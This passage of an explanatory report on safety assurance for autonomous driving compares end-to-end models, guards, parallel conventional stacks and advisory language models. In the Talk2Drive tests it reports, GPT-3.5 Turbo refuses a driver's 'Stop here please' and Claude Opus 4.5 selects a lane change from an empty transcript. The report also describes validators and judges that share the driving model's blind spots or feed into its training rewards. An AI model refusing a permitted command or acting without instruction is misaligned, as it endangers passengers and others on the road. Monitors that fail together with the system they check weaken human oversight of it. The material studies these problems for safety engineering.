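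Separate parts are also easier to test. Recorded images are enough to test a sign detector but not a model that drives, because the model's actions change what the cameras see next and how other drivers respond. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this as a reason for using simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts. After retraining an end-to-end model on worn signs, developers also have to recheck everything it does, including how it drives around cyclists.

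When a system is divided into modules, engineers can tell where a requirement belongs, which they can't with an end-to-end model, but they still have to show that the module meets it. Agarwal describes modular systems as made of "certifiable modules", but a pedestrian detector in its own module is still a network with no full specification. Modules can also interact badly, as in Waymo's school-bus recall, which began with a change to one function that caused trouble in another.

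### What the supplier knows and the carmaker doesn't

NVIDIA built Alpamayo-R1 on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that takes both images and text. NVIDIA had trained Cosmos-Reason further on 3.7 million question-and-answer samples, and the driving data included reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, another company's language model. A carmaker that fine-tunes Alpamayo-R1 and then finds unexpected behaviour may have to look for the cause in training done by three organisations.

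In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would release its training data as well as its models, because people could not otherwise "truly trust how the models came to be" (*NVIDIA CEO Unveils Self Driving Software at CES Amid Rising Competition*, 2026). KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) finds that NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1's weights and the code to run it, but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe. The open dataset that NVIDIA announced has just over 1,700 hours, about 2% of that, so by Huang's standard a carmaker can't fully trust Alpamayo 1.

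The gap now affects products. In August 2026, NVIDIA released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, under a licence that lets carmakers and suppliers fine-tune it and sell the result, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型*.

A carmaker that can't see the supplier's training data has at least two problems with its safety argument. Clause 10 requires separate datasets for training and evaluation, and the carmaker can't confirm this if its test images might be among the supplier's 80,000 hours of data. It can avoid this first problem by recording new test drives after the supplier has frozen the weights. Coverage is harder to establish, because nobody outside the supplier can check whether the training data included people in wheelchairs, for example. The carmaker has to test for that and for every other gap it can think of, and it has little basis for the prior confidence that would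 reduce testing.

A carmaker could instead train its own model. KE:SAI has published a much smaller camera-only model with its data, code and training recipe. Training takes under a day on one machine with eight processors, and KE:SAI reports that the model beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. This is a developer's result in simulation, but it suggests that traceable training needn't reduce performance much.

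### A language model that steers

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines proposals to let language models control cars. It separates "upstream" problems, which arise in the general-purpose model, from "downstream" ones, which arise when a carmaker puts the model into a particular vehicle. The carmaker has to assure both but controls only the second. This is clearest for value alignment, which in ISO/PAS 8800 covers the intent that people expect the system to follow as well as human values. The first two columns here follow the paper's mapping:

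| Method suggested in ISO/PAS 8800 | Equivalent for a language model | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Evaluations of the model alone or in the car | Supplier or carmaker |
| Ethical framework | Structured argument that the system is ethically acceptable | Mostly the carmaker |
| Value specification | Written instructions in the model's prompt | Carmaker |
| Reward modelling | Further training on human or AI feedback | Mostly the supplier |
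| Robustness testing | Tests on a well-defined task | Carmaker |

The carmaker's most direct tool is therefore a written instruction. Feakins and colleagues consider this tool untested in safety-critical uses until someone tries it in context.

The paper then presents a safety argument in GSN about delayed steering and splits the hazard by cause. Steering may come late because the model's values are misaligned, which the paper addresses using ISO/PAS 8800, or because the model is slow, which it addresses using ISO 21448. The argument about misalignment relies on choosing a suitable model, evaluating and fine-tuning it, and adding guardrails. The argument about slowness relies on computing hardware, model choice, and continuous testing and monitoring. The paper finds existing solutions incomplete for both causes because the evaluated models made errors, it is unclear how a safety monitor would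 work, and most of the models were too slow.

The evidence comes from Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one model, Whisper, transcribes the driver's speech and a language model then selects a command for the car. Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 commands to each of four language models:

| Language model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay at 30 mph | Agreement with a keyword rule |
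|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 62 m | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 61 m | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 70 m | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 1.4 km | 63% |

Transcription alone took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds on average, so a faster language model would not be enough to fix the delay.

The last column measures agreement with the keyword rule, not correctness, as Feakins and colleagues make clear. For "Please speed up", the rule selects a lane change to the left, and all four models got credit for selecting it too. The individual errors are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, replied that it could not assist, while the other three chose to stop. In another test, the driver asked to slow down and move right. Whisper produced an empty transcript,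 but Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a lane change to the left. The refusal is the paper's main example of misalignment, but it is a failure to stop. The lane change is closer to the steering hazard in the argument, although it was wrong rather than late.

Moving part of the requirement to ordinary code could address both errors. The keyword rule handled "Stop here please" correctly, so ordinary code could watch the transcript for the word "stop" and act without waiting for the language model. It could also block any command that follows an empty transcript. Whisper would still have to transcribe "stop" correctly, and it got roughly 9% to 17% of words wrong on average. A physical button would avoid the need for transcription.

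Feakins and colleagues go too far in concluding that models that reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives 160 to 190 milliseconds for a newer model on vehicle hardware. At 30 mph, a car travels about 2.5 metres in 190 milliseconds. These are company figures for a different task, and they don't establish the guaranteed upper limit that a safety requirement needs. The newer model writes out its reasoning only when the situation calls for it, so it may be slowest in the unusual scenes where time is short.

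### Four places to put a requirement

Developers who keep a large model in the car have four main options. For a stop sign, they would divide the work like this:

| Response | What developers allocate | Part that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Specify only the behaviour | Stop at 499 of 500 signs | The whole model |
| Require intermediate outputs | Report each sign and its position | An extra output of the model |
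| Run a conventional stack alongside | Override any path that runs a sign | Conventional perception and planning, and the switch between stacks |
| Limit the model to advice | Stop at the sign whatever the advice | The driving system that receives the advice |

### Specifying only the behaviour

Developers can still divide a requirement on the whole model by situation, such as fog or roadworks, rather than by part. They then learn in which situations the model fails, but not why.

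*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that public evidence for these models still consists mostly of benchmark results, not safety guarantees. Relative improvements can also be misleading. If a model left the road once in 100 simulated drives, a 35% reduction would lower the rate to about once in 154.

Road data can provide much stronger evidence. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 220 million driverless miles. This is the company's own analysis, and it covers a complete vehicle with lidar, maps and a separate check on every path. It shows that evidence from a whole vehicle can be convincing, but not that a pure end-to-end model could produce such evidence. The 220 million miles are also fewer than the 275 million fatality-free miles that, as calculated earlier, a claim about deaths would need.

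Of the developers discussed here, Wayve relies most openly on end-to-end learning. In its February 2026 funding announcement, published by the investor OTPP, Wayve claimed to have a "safety-by-design architecture" and a production-ready platform. That year, it advertised for an engineer to define the top-level claims, argument structure and evidence strategy of the safety cases for its first products. The post is independent of the engineering teams, which is good practice, but the advertisement suggests the safety argument was not yet settled. Wayve's consumer cars are due in 2027 and will start with hands-off driver assistance, in which the driver is still partly responsible for safety.

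Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its operating scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest driving record.

### Requiring outputs that testers can check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end, whose parts exchange learned numerical codes that people can't read. But the model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road, which Waymo uses to check the model's behaviour while driving. GM's design is similar, with readable tracks and maps alongside the learned codes. Agarwal argues, without giving test results, that this combines the scalability of end-to-end learning with easier validation.

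With such outputs, developers can test SR1 again. The difficulty is that the path doesn't have to depend on the output they test. Suppose a car approaches 10,000 stop signs and may run at most 20:

| | Car stops | Car drives through |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports the sign | 9,950 | 30 |
| Model doesn't report the sign | 15 | 5 |

The car runs 35 signs even though the model's sign output looks good enough, with only 20 signs missed. The model had correctly reported 30 of the 35 signs the car ran. The requirement on the sign output helps only if another part acts on that output. A guard that brakes for every reported sign could prevent up to 30 of the 35 failures and bring the car within its failure limit.

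*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) presents a guard of this kind. It sits between a finished driving model and the car's controls, reads the model's scene description, and applies five rules. The guard subtracts the brake command from the throttle command, and each rule about speed sets an upper limit on the result. If the model outputs 0.4 and a rule sets the limit at −0.5, the car brakes at half force. If a model lacks the outputs the guard needs, developers can add them without changing how the model drives. The guard can't help with the last five signs in the table because it depends on the same model to detect them.

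Waymo's check may have a similar weakness. The company calls its validation layer independent and a "hard backstop", but also describes it as AI-based, and according to the 2025 post, the driving model produces signals for validating paths. Waymo's simulator and its Critic, an AI that looks for bad driving, come from the same underlying model as the driving model, so a kind of object that the shared model overlooks could be missing from all three. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Waymo does not report in either post how often the driving model and its validation layer fail together.

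NVIDIA's models produce a different intermediate output, a written explanation of each decision. An explanation is useful evidence only if it matches what the car does. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that further training made explanations and actions 37% more consistent, so they had often disagreed before, and some disagreement probably remains. NVIDIA scores the quality of these explanations with another model, AlpaJudge, but it also uses the scores as rewards in training, so a high score is no longer independent evidence.

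### Running a conventional stack beside the model

Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) reports that Huang, speaking at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026, described Alpamayo as trained "literally from camera-in to actuation-out". NVIDIA claims that DRIVE AV, the software carmakers buy, pairs the end-to-end model with a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". Unlike the guard above, this second stack does its own perception, so it could detect a sign that the model misses.

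Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists another part, a "policy and safety evaluator". If this evaluator selects which stack to use, as its name suggests, it needs requirements as strict as those on the conventional stack, because the conventional stack cannot correct a model's path that the evaluator has wrongly accepted.

In slides from 2024, Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, analysed an arrangement in which a primary system proposes a path, a guardian judges whether the path is valid, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. The combination fails if the guardian accepts a bad path, if it rejects a bad path and the fallback is also wrong, or if it rejects a good path and the fallback is wrong. If each component fails independently with probability ε, each case has a probability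 of about ε². The total is then about 3ε², or 3 × 10⁻⁶ for ε = 10⁻³. But if the guardian accepts one bad path in ten, because it and the primary system tend to fail in the same scenes, the total rises to about 10⁻⁴, which is 34 times higher. Mobileye's theorem is correct, but it assumes that failures are independent, and developers have to demonstrate this for their own system.

Small experiments support the general design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system that runs the AI and the safety-critical software in isolated compartments on one computer, and demonstrates it on a pendulum and a small rover that uses lidar to avoid crashes. However, stopping a rover is much easier than finding a safe manoeuvre on a motorway.

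For NVIDIA's system, the published support consists mainly of certificates and ratings. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, describes those behind the Mercedes-Benz CLA:

- The testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity processes.
- NVIDIA's operating system conforms to ASIL D.
- TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems.
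- The car had the best overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, tested in 2025.

None of these achievements shows how many of the end-to-end model's errors the conventional stack catches. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that in October 2026 none of the European self-driving projects on NVIDIA's platform was yet a full commercial service, and most still needed approval.

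Mobileye's certificate has a similar limit. Mobileye (2026) reports that TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing its safety management system and recommended it under EU rules. The review covered processes, policies and responsibilities, so it is stronger evidence for how Mobileye manages safety than for its choice of architecture.

### Limiting the model to advice

Mobileye justifies its architecture by keeping generative models out of what it calls the safety loop. *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a slow vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes and passes structured hints, not paths, to the planning software. A separate fast system makes the reflexive decisions and includes the safety layer. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) adds that its basic safety rules (RSS) are written explicitly rather than learned, so developers can make ordinary code responsible for duties such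 as keeping a safe distance. Waymo also uses a vision-language model for hints, because it finds such models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space.

Mobileye claims that the slow system's decisions don't affect safety. Whether that is true depends on what happens when the slow system's advice is missing. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. The fast system detects room to pass, and the language model identifies the fire as a reason to turn round. If no other component recognises the fire, the language model has a safety function, regardless of how the design documents classify it.

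As with the hydrogen forecasts, developers can check whether the language model needs a safety requirement by leaving it out of the calculation. Suppose a car meets a police officer directing traffic once in 10,000 miles, and the fast system alone makes a dangerous mistake in one of every ten such encounters, or once in 100,000 miles. If the limit is one dangerous mistake in 500,000 miles, the language model must prevent at least four of every five. Developers should make that a requirement for the language model and test whether the model meets it.

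Wrong advice matters too, as the remote assistant's mistake about the school bus in Austin showed. Developers could prevent errors like this by having the car accept only advice that makes it more cautious, such as slowing down or choosing another route. The fast system would then need no protection against wrong advice to go. But the car would also have to ignore an officer who waves it through a red light, and it would block the junction until somebody else took responsibility for moving it.
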